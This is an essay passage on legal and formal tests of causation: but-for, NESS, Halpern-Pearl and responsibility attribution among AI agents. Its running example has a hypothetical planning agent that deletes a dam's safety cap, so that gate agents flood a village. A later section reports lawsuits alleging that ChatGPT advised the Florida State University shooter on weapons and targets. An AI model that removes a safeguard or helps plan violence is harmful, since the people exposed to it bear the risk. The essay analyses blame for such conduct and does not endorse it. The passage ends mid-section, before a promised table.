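A test for causes also has to distinguish an action that produced the harm from one that would have produced it otherwise. In a much-discussed puzzle, a traveller crossing a desert has two enemies. One poisons the water in the traveller's keg. The other, who doesn't know about the poison, empties the keg, and the traveller dies of thirst. Neither action passes the but-for test, because the traveller would still have died of thirst without the poisoning, and would have died of poison if the keg hadn't been emptied.

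Wright answers that a set is sufficient only if everything in it actually happened. The traveller went without water long enough to die of thirst, and the emptying of the keg was a necessary part of that. Death by poisoning requires the victim to drink the poison, which the traveller never did. So the enemy who emptied the keg caused the death and the poisoner did not. This is true even if thirst kills more slowly than the poison, so that emptying the keg lengthened the traveller's life. The same reasoning applies to two flows that arrive an hour apart. Water can ruin a house only if it arrives before the house is already ruined, and only the early flow did.

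Jane Stapleton, another tort scholar, objected that the poisoner had already doomed the traveller. Wright replied that reducing someone's life expectancy is not the same as causing their death. Courts could make people pay for the reduction alone, but have generally declined to.

Stapleton's version of the example is harder for Wright. In it, the poison is so pungent that the traveller would never have drunk the water. The keg therefore held no usable water once it was poisoned, and the traveller was going to die of thirst whether or not anyone emptied it. Wright still picks the emptying as the cause, because the traveller never noticed the poison and never refused the water. This is less convincing, because being in a desert with nothing drinkable seems sufficient for death by thirst, and the poisoner had brought that about before the other enemy arrived.

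### Safeguards that both failed

Omissions raise the same problem, but according to Fischer, courts often fail to recognise it in this form. In a 1928 Alabama case, a company rented out a car with bad brakes, and the driver failed to brake before hitting a pedestrian. The company could argue that good brakes would have made no difference because the driver did not use them, and the driver could argue that braking would have made no difference because the brakes did not work. The court did not hold the company liable.

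Wright first tried to justify such results by saying that a failure to brake has its effect whether or not the brakes work, whereas bad brakes have an effect only if someone tries to use them. Fischer was among those who noticed that swapping the two failures in this argument leads to the opposite conclusion. Fischer thinks that facts alone cannot settle these cases and that courts have to decide them on policy grounds.

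Wright returned to the problem in 2001 and proposed a rule based on sequence. Braking begins when the driver presses the pedal, and the state of the brakes matters only after that. The driver never pressed the pedal, so the sequence failed at its first step and only the driver's failure was a cause. Wright contrasted this with an example from Hart and Honoré, in which two people must each turn off a switch to prevent a fire and neither does. Both omissions are causes because neither switch depends on the other.

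Wright and Puppe later agreed on another formula, under which the causes are whichever conditions first irrevocably guaranteed that the safeguard would fail. Taken literally, this could reverse the result. The bad brakes guaranteed that failure once the car was on the road with no chance of a repair, which was before the driver needed to brake.

The two rules can also give different answers at the dam. Suppose the alarm only alerts a warden, who then leads people to high ground, and that on day 19 the warden left for a town two days' journey away. Under the rule about sequence, muting the alarm caused the drownings, because the rescue should have begun with the alarm, and the warden's absence had no effect. But the supervisor could have switched the alarm back on until the last minute, while nobody could have got the warden back in time, so the cause seems to be the warden's absence under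 the later formula. An engineer who wants to prevent more deaths doesn't need to choose between these answers, because repairing only one of the two safeguards would save nobody.

### Does the test assume what it explains?

The main objection to NESS is that it relies on an unexplained notion of sufficiency. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, call a condition lawfully sufficient for an outcome if the outcome follows from the condition together with the laws of nature. A condition can be sufficient in this sense without causing the outcome. In the right circumstances, a rapid fall in a barometer may guarantee that a storm will follow, but it does not cause the storm.

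Fumerton and Kress's main example is a ship that cannot reach port because a bridge has collapsed across the river. Another bridge has collapsed farther along. Wright had argued that the farther bridge was not a cause of the delay because the ship never got to it. Fumerton and Kress reply that the set of sufficient conditions doesn't have to include the ship's getting there. If the channel ahead is blocked and there is no other route, it follows that the ship will not arrive, and the farther bridge's collapse is a necessary element of that set.

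By the same reasoning, the late flow at the dam counts as a cause. If a flow of 600 is coming down the valley toward the houses, they will be in ruins by nightfall, whether or not something else ruins them first. Wright could exclude both the farther bridge and the late flow by requiring causal sufficiency, meaning that the set must lead to the harm through a causal chain, but that would make his definition of a cause circular.

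Wright acknowledges that the two critics showed he needed to be more explicit, and says he had always meant causal sufficiency. He explains this using causal laws, which have an "if" part and a "then" part. A set is causally sufficient when everything in both parts actually occurred and the law runs only from the "if" part to the "then" part. Wright and Puppe, following Mill, add that people discover these laws through observation and experiment, especially by changing one condition while holding the others constant. An investigator can therefore know, before looking into any particular flood, that water has to reach a house to ruin it.

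This answer is more useful to an investigator than to a philosopher. Changing one condition at a time is already a way of finding causes, so the resulting laws are causal and leave the general notion of causation undefined. Fumerton and Kress accept that a test based on causal sufficiency could still be valuable. They write that if the law is waiting for philosophers to define causation, it "had better be very patient indeed". The lack of a definition matters in practice when nobody knows the relevant laws. Engineers understand how water moves down a valley much better than they understand when a message from one AI agent will lead another to open a gate.

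The sufficient-set test can also fail when the harm depends on chance. In another example from Fumerton and Kress, someone plants a bomb that goes off when a radioactive element decays, which could take a minute or two thousand years. It explodes after five minutes and destroys a house. Planting the bomb obviously caused the damage, but it was not part of any sufficient set, because nothing made the explosion certain. The but-for test gives the right answer here. If a neighbour had also planted an ordinary bomb that would have destroyed the house ten minutes later, both tests would fail.

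Puppe would count a condition as a cause if it raised the objective probability of the harm. Wright and Puppe report that Wright rejects this view because it seems to make anything that increased the risk a cause of the harm that followed.

### Removing the rivals first

Stapleton's alternative, the "targeted but-for" test, does not use sets. An action is a cause if other factors can be removed until the harm would still happen with the action but not without it. With ten gates of 60 each, removing one gate leaves 540, which is still enough for the harm. Removing the gate under test as well leaves 480, which is not enough, so that gate is a cause.

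Wright objects that the test cannot handle preemption. If one removes the emptying of the keg, the traveller still dies, but of poison. If one also removes the poison, the traveller lives, so the poisoner counts as a cause. Stapleton added that one may not remove a factor that had completely preempted the action under test. Wright calls this circular, because one must already know which action preempted the other. Fumerton and Kress made much the same complaint about Wright. Formal causal models, which represent such removals with equations, also need rules about what one may change.

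The table shows which actions count as causes under each test, using Stapleton's test without the added restriction. In the dam example, the harm is the ruin of the houses.

| Case | But-for | NESS, as Wright applies it | Targeted but-for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gates of 600 at once | Neither | Both | Both |
| Ten gates of 60 | None | All ten | All ten |
| One gate of 600 and one of 300 at once | Large gate | Both | Large gate |
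| Two flows of 600 an hour apart | Neither | Early flow | Both |
| Desert traveller | Neither enemy | Enemy who emptied the keg | Both enemies |

In 2015 Stapleton proposed an "extended but-for" test. A factor is a cause only if, without it, either the harm or an actual contribution to one of the harm's positive requirements would not exist. The gate of 300 should now count as a cause, because without it some of the water would be missing. Wright and Puppe call this test circular as well, since it leaves "contribution" undefined. They also report that Stapleton uses it to deny that an omission is a cause unless the omission passes the ordinary but-for test. On that view, neither the bad brakes nor the failure to use them caused the pedestrian's injury.

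### The order of the tests

Wright does not expect juries to work with minimal sufficient sets. He suggests that they start with the but-for test and stop if the action passes. If the action fails but still seems to have contributed, they check whether it was sufficient without the other actions and whether anything interrupted it before it could cause the harm. If it fails that test too, they ask whether it played any part, however small, in a complete account of how the harm happened.

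In the dam case, an investigator would identify the deletion of the cap as a cause at the first step and the two gates of 600 at the second. The investigator would need the third step to identify the ten gates of 60, by showing that water from all ten reached the village and totaled more than 500. No step would identify the late flow as a cause, provided that someone had recorded when each flow arrived.

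Under Stapleton's targeted test, the investigator would instead simulate the flood with different combinations of gates shut. This simulation is easy with a good model of the river, but the test would wrongly include the late flow unless the investigator also checked arrival times. On Fischer's view, the investigator of the muted alarm and the absent warden should report that either failure alone was enough to prevent the rescue, and leave the choice between them to whoever decides on policy.

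## Testing for causes in a formal model

The NESS test and Stapleton's targeted test both leave the investigator to decide informally what may change and what must stay the same. Computer scientists have tried to make that decision precise with causal models, in which equations describe how each variable depends on others.

### Structural equations

A model of the dam with two gates of 600 needs five variables. D is 1 if the planning agent deletes the cap and 0 if it leaves the cap alone. A and B are the flows that the two gate agents try to release, 600 or 0. T is the total release, and F is 1 if the village floods and 0 if it stays dry. Two equations connect them:

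T = A + B if D = 1, and the smaller of A + B and 500 if D = 0

F = 1 if T > 500, and 0 otherwise

The values of D, A and B (here 1, 600 and 600) come from outside the equations. They are the context, and together with the equations they determine the values of all the other variables. The equations are "structural" because they work in one direction only. Shutting a gate lowers T, but lowering T in some other way would not shut a gate.

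To find out what a change would have led to, one sets the variable to its new value, ignores whatever normally determines it, and re-solves the remaining equations. Setting D to 0 gives T = 500 and F = 0, so the deletion passes the but-for test. Setting A to 0 gives T = 600 and F = 1, so gate A fails it.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and another computer scientist, Judea Pearl, published a definition of "actual cause" for such models in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. In the modified version, a set of actions is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

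1. The actions and the harm both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that the harm would not have happened if those variables had kept their actual values and the actions had been different.
3. No smaller set of the same actions meets the first two conditions.

The second condition does most of the work. In symbols, it requires that

[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

where X stands for the actions, x′ for their alternative values, W for the variables held fixed, w for the actual values of those variables, and φ for the harm. If W is empty, this is the but-for test, so any single action that passes the but-for test is a cause. The third condition removes irrelevant extras, as the necessity requirement does in the NESS test.

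If two gates each release 300, shutting either one leaves 300 and prevents the flood, so each opening is a cause. If each releases 600, shutting gate A still leaves 600, which is enough for a flood. Holding other facts at their actual values doesn't change this, because gate B released 600 and the total was 1,200, so neither opening is a cause by itself. But shutting both gates prevents the flood, so the two openings together are one cause, and Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause". The older versions also allowed gate B to take a value it never had, such as 0, so they counted each opening as a cause in its own right. Halpern sees the change as an advantage because the modified version distinguishes two actions that were each enough from two that were both needed. For most practical purposes, an investigator can read "part of a cause" as "cause".

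In the variant with ten gates of 60, shutting any two prevents the flood. There are 45 such pairs, so the flood has 45 causes, and each gate is part of nine of them. With one gate of 400 and two of 200, the large gate is a cause by itself and the two small gates together are another cause.

The case of a gate of 600 and a gate of 300 is harder. Only the large gate is a cause. The small one isn't even part of a cause, because a set containing both gates breaks the third condition. Halpern discusses a river in which one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant and another dumps 60, when 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified version, only the first company is a cause. Under the older versions, the second company was also a cause if the first could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, and it seems strange for the answer to depend on that. Halpern is unsure what the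 right answer is and notes that the law would typically count the second company as a contributor. Wright would count it too.

The definitions once seemed closer. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) showed that a version of the NESS test agreed with the then-current Halpern-Pearl definition under conditions that held in all of Halpern and Pearl's examples.

### Suzy, Billy and the missing variable

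In Lewis's example, Suzy's rock reaches the bottle before Billy's. A model that contains only the two throws and the shattering has the same structure as two gates of 600, so the throws count as a joint cause. The model omits the fact that only Suzy's rock hit the bottle.

Halpern and Pearl therefore added a variable for each hit:

- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits the intact bottle if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
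- The bottle shatters if either rock hits it.

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If we remove Billy's throw instead, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle breaks whichever facts we hold fixed, so Billy's throw is not a cause or part of one. The same method works for two flows that reach the village an hour apart, as long as the model has a variable for which flow ruined the houses.

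This makes the answer depend on which variables the modeller includes. Halpern shows how much the choice can matter, using a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist's match were each enough to start. The example also works with two gates of 600 that open together. Suppose the modeller adds a variable, N, which is 1 if gate B is open while gate A is shut, and writes that the village floods if gate A is open or N is 1. Under the new equations, the village floods in exactly the same circumstances as before. But N was actually 0, and if the modeller holds it at 0 and shuts gate A, there is no flood. Gate A is now the only cause, and gate B is not even part of a cause. A mirror-image variable would make gate B the only cause instead.

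Halpern defends this because someone who includes only one such variable has shown that they care only about whether that mechanism was at work. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain a fire to someone who asked about lightning. It is much less reasonable if the company that supplied gate B is paying for the model. A partial safeguard is to treat actions that did the same thing alike. If the modeller adds variables for "only gate A", "only gate B" and "both", each gate becomes a cause in its own right.

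The same problem occurs in engineering. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) uses an older version of the definition to compare two logically equivalent models of a doorbell. One model has an extra variable that merely combines two others, and adding it stops an event from counting as a cause.

### Sequences of decisions

The gate agents in these models act once, but real agents act many times, see only part of the situation and react to one another. A standard model of such agents is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, every agent receives an observation, updates its information state (whatever it bases its decisions on) and chooses an action. The world then moves to a new state with some probability.

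Probabilities are not enough for attribution, which concerns one particular run. Suppose it happened to rain heavily on day 12. An investigator who changed an action on day 10 and simulated the rest afresh might get a drought, and the village would stay dry for reasons that had nothing to do with the action. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, solve this by turning the process into a causal model. They write each new state as a fixed function of the previous state, the agents' actions and a random input:

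S(t) = g(S(t−1), A(t−1), U(t))

Equations of the same kind determine observations, information states and actions. To find out what would have happened otherwise, we keep every random input U from the actual run, replace the action and recalculate everything after it. So the same rain falls on day 12, and the other agents respond to the new situation in their usual way.

This requires the right function g, and several functions can fit the same probabilities. Suppose a gate jams one time in ten whether its motor runs fast or slowly, and on day 20 the motor ran slowly and the gate jammed. If the motor had run fast, the gate would still have jammed if debris caused the jam, but it would probably have opened if each speed has its own independent fault. Years of jam statistics could be identical in both cases. Triantafyllou and colleagues use a class of functions, called Gumbel-Max models, that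 rules out one type of implausible answer, and they acknowledge that this choice can significantly affect claims about causes.

They object to how the Halpern-Pearl definition handles agents that react to each other. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. The modified definition lets us hold the poisoned wine fixed while moving the antidote to the wine. The victim then lives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But if the antidote had gone into the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, and the victim would still have died. Halpern's usual remedy is to ignore alternatives that are less normal than what actually happened. In this case, that rules out too much. The victim lives only if the poison and the antidote end up in the same drink, which is abnormal with a watchful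 assassin, so even the poisoning no longer counts as a cause.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a two-step definition of a cause. The investigator starts with a minimal set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the harm, while all other agents react as they normally would. The investigator then checks whether each agent in the set would have had the same information state when it acted as it had in the actual run. If so, its action belongs to the cause. If not, the action is only a contingency, a condition assumed when testing the cause.

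In the bodyguard example, changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so the poisoning is the only cause. The second step matters in another example, in which an assassin poisons the water early but would have done so later if it had still been clean. The victim survives only if the assassin refrains both times, so the plain but-for test makes the early poisoning and the later inaction a joint cause of death. Under the new definition, the early poisoning is the cause and the later inaction is a contingency, because the assassin would have found clean water without the early poisoning. The dam equivalent is a backup agent that opens its gate only if the main gate stays shut.

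The second step can also go wrong. Suppose gate A opens, gate B's agent sees this and releases another 600 anyway, and the two flows reach the village together. Preventing the flood requires shutting both gates. But with gate A shut, gate B's agent would have seen something different, so its action becomes a contingency and gate A is the only cause. Gate B's agent would have been part of the cause if it had acted without looking, and it is hard to see why looking first should exclude it.

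Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the definitions on a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Two agents play two opponents, and each player starts with cards numbered 1 to N. In each round, the team that plays the higher total wins a prize card. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games that the agents had failed to win and searched for the plays that caused the failure. Even in short games, they found many causes. In one five-round game that ended in a draw, the search found 19 combinations of a cause, an alternative and a contingency.

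The agents make a total of 12 plays in a six-round game. In at least half of these games, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition included at least two plays in causes even though the agent would have had different information, and the but-for test included at least three. Correcting for this and for causes with unnecessary contingencies changed the agents' degrees of responsibility. The maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on how the researchers calculated responsibility. The choice of definition therefore matters in practice, but these results can't show which definition is right, because the new one avoids both kinds of error by construction.

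### The cost of searching

Halpern proved that checking whether a single action is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the model grows. The 2022 experiments searched exhaustively, which is feasible for a short card game but not for twenty days of messages between agents.

*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method that many game-playing programs use to spend more time on promising moves. The program picks a time step, an agent and an alternative action, and then either stops or adds another change. When it finds a combination of changes that would have prevented the outcome, it skips larger combinations that include those changes. The table shows how many simulated steps the program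 needed to find the exact degrees of responsibility in two card games with ten-card hands.

| Game | Tree search, at most | Exhaustive search, up to |
|---|---|---|
| Euchre | 420,000 steps | more than 10 billion steps |
| Spades | 350,000 steps | more than 6.2 billion steps |

The experiments covered combinations of at most four actions. That limit keeps the answers readable, but it could miss the causes of a heavily overdetermined harm. If ten gates release 120 each, six must be shut to prevent the flood, so a search limited to four actions would find no cause.

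The figures in the table are also for the case where the program was given every random input. When it had to infer them from the record, it drew ten plausible sets of inputs and averaged the results. Its estimates were within 0.25 of the correct degrees in more than 75% of runs, but it often missed the exact values even with enough steps to solve each set. Triantafyllou and Radanovic conclude that unlimited computing power would not fix this if the record contains too little information about the random inputs.

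### Facts that nobody chose

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, object that the Halpern-Pearl definition singles out Suzy by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, even though Billy never decided to miss. They prefer to compare agents' strategies only with other strategies. They count a group as causally responsible for an outcome if it could have avoided the outcome by acting differently while everyone else kept the same strategy, and no smaller group could have. They prove that this matches the but-for test applied to groups. Suzy and Billy are therefore equally responsible. They compare the pair to two assassins who shoot someone at the same time without knowing about each other, and say we would hold both responsible whichever bullet arrived first.

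Adding a landslide to the dam example is one way to test the objection. Gate A's flow ruins the houses, and a landslide stops gate B's flow before it reaches them. If rain caused the landslide, it would still have blocked gate B's flow with gate A shut, and the houses would have survived. Gate A alone is therefore the cause under both accounts, because Baier and colleagues hold nature's random events fixed too, although nobody chose them. If gate A's flow caused the landslide, then shutting gate A would have let gate B's flow reach the houses. The Halpern-Pearl definition can hold the landslide fixed and name gate A, while Baier and colleagues would name the two gates jointly.

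The better objection to holding the landslide fixed in the second version is that it was an effect of the action being removed, not that nobody chose it, since nobody chose it in the first version either. Billy's miss was also an effect of the action being removed, since his rock missed only because Suzy's had already hit the bottle. Halpern has acknowledged the difficulty. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, quote him as saying in 2018 that fixing Billy's miss is "sort of violating the way the world works", but that he seemed to need it to get the right results.

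Holding fixed only what agents chose would not help either. The assassin chose to poison the wine, and holding that choice fixed made the bodyguard count as a cause. Baier and colleagues would avoid this mistake by holding fixed the assassin's strategy of poisoning whichever drink has no antidote. This is the most useful part of their proposal for systems of AI agents, because an investigator often needs to understand how the agents react to one another.

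The two assassins are a less persuasive example about causes. Both are equally to blame, but if one bullet killed the victim before the other hit, only one assassin caused the death. Identifying a joint cause is enough for an engineer who has to correct both gate agents anyway, but not for a court that has to decide who ruined the houses. The 2022 definition from Triantafyllou and colleagues has the same limitation, because it considers only changes to agents' actions. If neither gate agent could see what the other was doing, the definition treats their actions as a joint cause even when their flows arrive an hour apart.

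### Running NESS as a program

Sarmiento and colleagues work from what actually happened, rather than holding facts fixed in an imagined world. They use an action language, which describes the world as facts that are true or false and events that change them. Some events are agents' actions, and others happen automatically when their conditions are met.

An event is a direct cause of a fact if the fact was false before the event, the event made it true, and it stayed true until the time in question. If a harm requires several facts, the program searches for minimal combinations of facts that were sufficient for the harm and finds the events that caused each fact. It then traces the causes of those events back to the agents' actions.

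In the main example, a village loses its drinking water because of pollution in a lake. A speaker factory and a medicine factory each discharge enough wastewater to overwhelm the village's waterworks, the medicine factory because its treatment plant is broken. If both start production together, the program identifies both factories and the broken treatment plant as causes. If the speaker factory starts a few hours earlier, the lake is already too polluted when the medicine factory's discharge arrives, so the medicine factory is not a cause.

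In the dam case, the program would correctly count the planning agent's deletion of the cap on day 0 as a cause despite the delay, because there was still no cap on day 20. The program would exclude a late flow because the houses were already in ruins.

Sarmiento and colleagues prove that their logic program finds all the causes that their definition implies and no others. The proof does not guarantee that the description of the world given to the program is right. That description must treat time as discrete steps, leave out chance, and list every combination of facts that triggers a flood. For ten gates of 60, that means listing ten groups of nine. For a gate of 600 and a gate of 300, "the large gate is open" is enough to trigger a flood, so the program would leave out the small gate. To get Wright's answer, the engineer would have to divide the large gate's water into portions.

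### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes the field as a cycle of proposals, counterexamples and new proposals. Much of the argument is about a few stock examples. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) criticises a group of definitions whose proponents rely heavily on two of these examples, an early preemption case and a switch, and reject any rival definition that gets either one wrong. The paper suggests that a theory of causation may need a more systematic foundation than intuitions about examples.

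Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, tries to base a test for causes on the purpose of causal statements, which he says is to help people learn and communicate how a system works. Someone who isn't sure that a model is correct should also consider simpler versions, in which one variable no longer influences another and whatever it used to determine is left open. On this test, an action is a cause if, in some such version, the harm might not have happened without it.

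In the Suzy and Billy example, Beckers removes the link between Billy's hit and the shattering. The bottle now shatters if Suzy's rock hits it, and otherwise may or may not shatter. Without Suzy's throw it might have survived, so her throw is a cause. None of the permitted simplifications makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw. Beckers gets the usual answer without supposing that Billy's rock would have missed, but the model must still include a variable for each hit.

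The table applies four of the definitions to the dam. It assumes that each gate is either fully open or shut, that no gate agent sees what another does, and that, where it matters, the model records which flow ruined the houses. "Jointly" means that the gates are a cause only when taken together.

| Case | Modified Halpern-Pearl | Information states (2022) | NESS program (2022) | Simplified models (2025) |
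|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two gates of 300 | Each gate | Each gate | Each gate | Each gate |
| Two gates of 600 at once | Both jointly | Both jointly | Each gate | Each gate |
| Ten gates of 60 | Every pair jointly | Every pair jointly | Each gate | Each gate |
| One gate of 600 and one of 300 at once | Large gate | Large gate | Large gate | Large gate |
| Two flows of 600 an hour apart | Early gate | Both jointly | Early gate | Early gate |

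Other recent proposals stay closer to the but-for test. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) argues that a simple definition close to but-for is possible in a language that describes actions in enough detail. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) covers systems that also change continuously between actions, as a rising river does. It replaces the proposed cause, and any later actions whose effects that cause preempted, with no action, then checks whether the harm still occurs. At the dam, this means shutting both the early gate and the late gate. But the check requires already knowing that the early flow preempted the late one, which was Wright's complaint about Stapleton's test. It is therefore better for confirming a cause than for finding one.

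*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) keeps Halpern's three conditions but applies them to other ways of representing what would have happened. The modeller specifies which facts may be held fixed. An investigator who agreed with Baier and colleagues could allow only agents' decisions, while one who wanted to separate the early flow from the late one could include what each flow did on arrival. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) also requires the modeller to list the suspected causes and the facts that may be held fixed. Both methods still depend on the modeller's choices, but those choices are written down, so the supplier of gate A can dispute them.

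## Tracing a cause across a long delay

The planning agent deleted the cap twenty days before the flood, and the gate agents opened their gates just before it. Hiller and Heitzig (2021), in *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, argue that time by itself makes no difference, so the delay alone would not make the deletion the weaker cause. Their subject is climate change, where decades can separate an emission from the damage. Economists often discount future damage because people tend to care more about the present. Hiller and Heitzig do not discount responsibility, because it depends on causation, which "does not decrease simply due to time". In their example, someone who plants a bomb with a fifty-year timer causes the explosion just as much as if it had gone off the same afternoon.

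Events still often seem less causal the longer ago they happened. A person's birth is a necessary condition of a crime they commit decades later, yet hardly anyone would call it a cause. Hiller and Heitzig attribute this to other influences that interfere in the meantime. On the definition they adopt, an event is a cause to the degree that it raised the probability of the outcome, and interference can lower that degree. For instance, a pollutant that decays is less likely to do harm in the distant future.

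Suppose an automatic check at the dam has a 5% chance each day of detecting that the cap is missing and restoring it. On day 0, the probability that the cap will still be missing on day 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the gates were due to open on day 100, the probability that it would still be missing then would be 0.6%. Without the check, it would be 100% on either day. A longer delay therefore makes the deletion less likely to cause a flood only because it gives the check more chances to restore the cap. After the flood, an investigator knows that the check did not restore the cap, and the deletion passes the but-for test as clearly after 100 days as after one.

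Hiller and Heitzig assign probabilities to random events but generally not to other people's choices, because otherwise each soldier in a firing squad could escape responsibility by pointing out that somebody else would probably have shot the prisoner. If the safeguard at the dam were an engineer who usually restored missing caps, the planning agent's developers could not use that habit as an excuse.

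### Chains that break in the middle

A long delay usually means a long chain of events. Tracing that chain back one link at a time, such as from a flood to an open gate and then to whatever opened the gate, can identify the wrong action as the cause. This is because one event can cause a second, and the second can cause a third, without the first causing the third.

Suppose the deletion triggers an automatic notice, an engineer reads it and restores the cap, and the repair keeps the village dry on day 20. Each step causes the next, but it would be odd to say the deletion kept the village dry, since the village would also have been dry if nobody had touched the cap.

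Lewis accepted such conclusions in *Causation As Influence*. In his version, Black makes a threatening move in a contest, Red replies, and the reply wins Red the contest. Lewis counts Black's move as a cause of Red's victory. He thinks people resist this partly because such moves generally help Black, which is a poor guide to what happened in this contest. His theory of causation may be tenable, but it would give an investigator a very long list of causes, including some that made the harm no more likely.

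The same structure can wrongly list an event as a cause. Suppose the cap is already missing and gate A is due to release 600. Its motor fails, so its agent passes the job to gate B, which releases 600 and floods the village. Gate B would have stayed shut without the failure, and the village would not have flooded without gate B's release, so each link passes the but-for test. But if the motor had worked, gate A would have flooded the village just as badly, so the failure is not a but-for cause of the flood.

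Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, whether the motor failure caused the flood depends on how the model represents the gates. If the model has a single variable for which gate opened, the failure is not a cause. If it has a separate variable for each gate, one can hold gate A shut, as it actually was, while supposing that the motor worked. Neither gate then opens and the village stays dry, so the failure counts as a cause. An engineer looking for something to fix would do better to ask directly whether preventing each early event would have prevented the flood. Repairing the motor would not have prevented it, but restoring the cap would have, however many events came in between.

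### How the law cuts chains short

Any harm has causes going back indefinitely, so courts need a stopping point. American lawyers traditionally call this limit "proximate cause", and the Third Restatement calls it "scope of liability".

A proximate cause does not have to be close in time. The 1965 Restatement lists elapsed time as a consideration, but under its commentary, no lapse of time by itself excuses conduct whose influence clearly remained substantial. The commentary's reason for considering time is much the same as Hiller and Heitzig's: over a long period, many other factors may have contributed, and some may be impossible to prove. Statutes separately set deadlines for suing, which cause particular trouble when injuries emerge slowly.

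Foreseeability is a more important limit. In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil in Sydney Harbour, and about two days later molten metal from welding on a wharf set the oil alight. The Privy Council, the London court that then heard final appeals from Australia, ruled in 1961 that the ship's operators did not have to pay the wharf's owners, because they could not reasonably have foreseen that the oil would burn on water. In 1966 the same court ruled for the owners of two other ships damaged in the fire, because the evidence in that case showed that a competent engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire. The spill had caused both losses in the same way, so the rulings differed because of foreseeability rather than causation.

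Courts sometimes stop tracing a cause for more practical reasons. In *Enright v. Eli Lilly* (1991), a woman took the drug DES while pregnant. According to the suit, the drug damaged her daughter's reproductive system, which led about two decades later to the premature birth of a disabled granddaughter. New York's highest court did not allow the granddaughter's claim against the manufacturers, largely to keep liability within manageable limits, and it did not need to find a break in the causal chain to reach that result.

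An intervening act, one that occurs between the original action and the harm, can also end liability. Hart and Honoré found that courts usually did not trace a cause back past another person's free, deliberate and informed act if that person intended the harm. Many modern American courts ask instead whether the later act was one of the risks that made the original conduct careless. Under this test, a hotel that leaves its guests' doors without locks cannot avoid liability for a burglary by arguing that the burglar acted freely.

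Both approaches trace the dam disaster back to the deletion. The gate agents did not know the cap was gone, so their acts were not informed, and the cap was there to prevent an excessive release. A saboteur who learned of the deletion and opened the gates to drown the village would be a harder case. Under Hart and Honoré's principle, the disaster would be traced back only as far as the saboteur, but under the newer approach it could still be traced to whoever was responsible for the deletion, provided that the cap was partly a defence against sabotage.

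### The suits over the Florida State University shooting

OpenAI is now relying on limits of this kind in court. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Fortune (2026) reported that prosecutors say OpenAI's ChatGPT advised Phoenix Ikner, the man charged with the shooting, on which gun and ammunition to use and on where and when he would find the most potential victims. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued OpenAI in May 2026.

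An OpenAI spokesperson replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, and had not encouraged anything illegal. The first point amounts to a but-for argument, since the gunman might have carried out the same attack using information he could easily have found elsewhere. But that does not settle whether the answers contributed. If he used them, the other sources resemble the late flow at the dam, which would have ruined the houses if they had not already been ruined.

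According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a woman's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Under Florida law, foreseeability matters to both duty and proximate cause. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), the state's supreme court explained that a duty of care depends on whether the defendant's conduct foreseeably created a general zone of risk. Proximate cause depends on whether the specific injury was foreseeable, although the defendant need not have foreseen exactly how it would happen.

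Much therefore depends on how one describes what OpenAI had to foresee. Joshi said in a statement that the company "knew this would happen" because it had happened before. She could be right that some user would eventually plan an attack with ChatGPT's help, even if nobody at OpenAI could have identified this user or this plan. That general risk may be enough to establish a duty to build the product carefully, but a duty to warn about a particular person seems to require more, such as signs of the plan in his conversations.

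The shooting was also a deliberate act by someone else, so responsibility would normally stop with the gunman under Hart and Honoré's principle. Under the newer approach, a court would ask whether the chatbot's design was careless and, if so, whether violent misuse was one of the risks that made it careless.

The latest reported step is a filing in which a woman whose husband died in the attack argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not cover OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court has apparently not yet ruled on the company's request, and a ruling on free speech could end a case without any finding about causation. In August, Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* that a survivor had filed a separate federal suit against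 OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies.

### How learning systems bridge a delay

Courts can decide how far to trace a cause after studying the particular chain of events. A learning system usually applies a fixed rule to every delay. The most common rule is discounting, which multiplies a later reward or penalty by γ, a number slightly below 1, once for each step between it and the action. With γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives 500 steps after an action shrinks to 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of its original size. With γ = 0.999, about 61% remains.

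The result depends on how often the agent acts. The table shows how much of the flood penalty would reach the deletion twenty days earlier.

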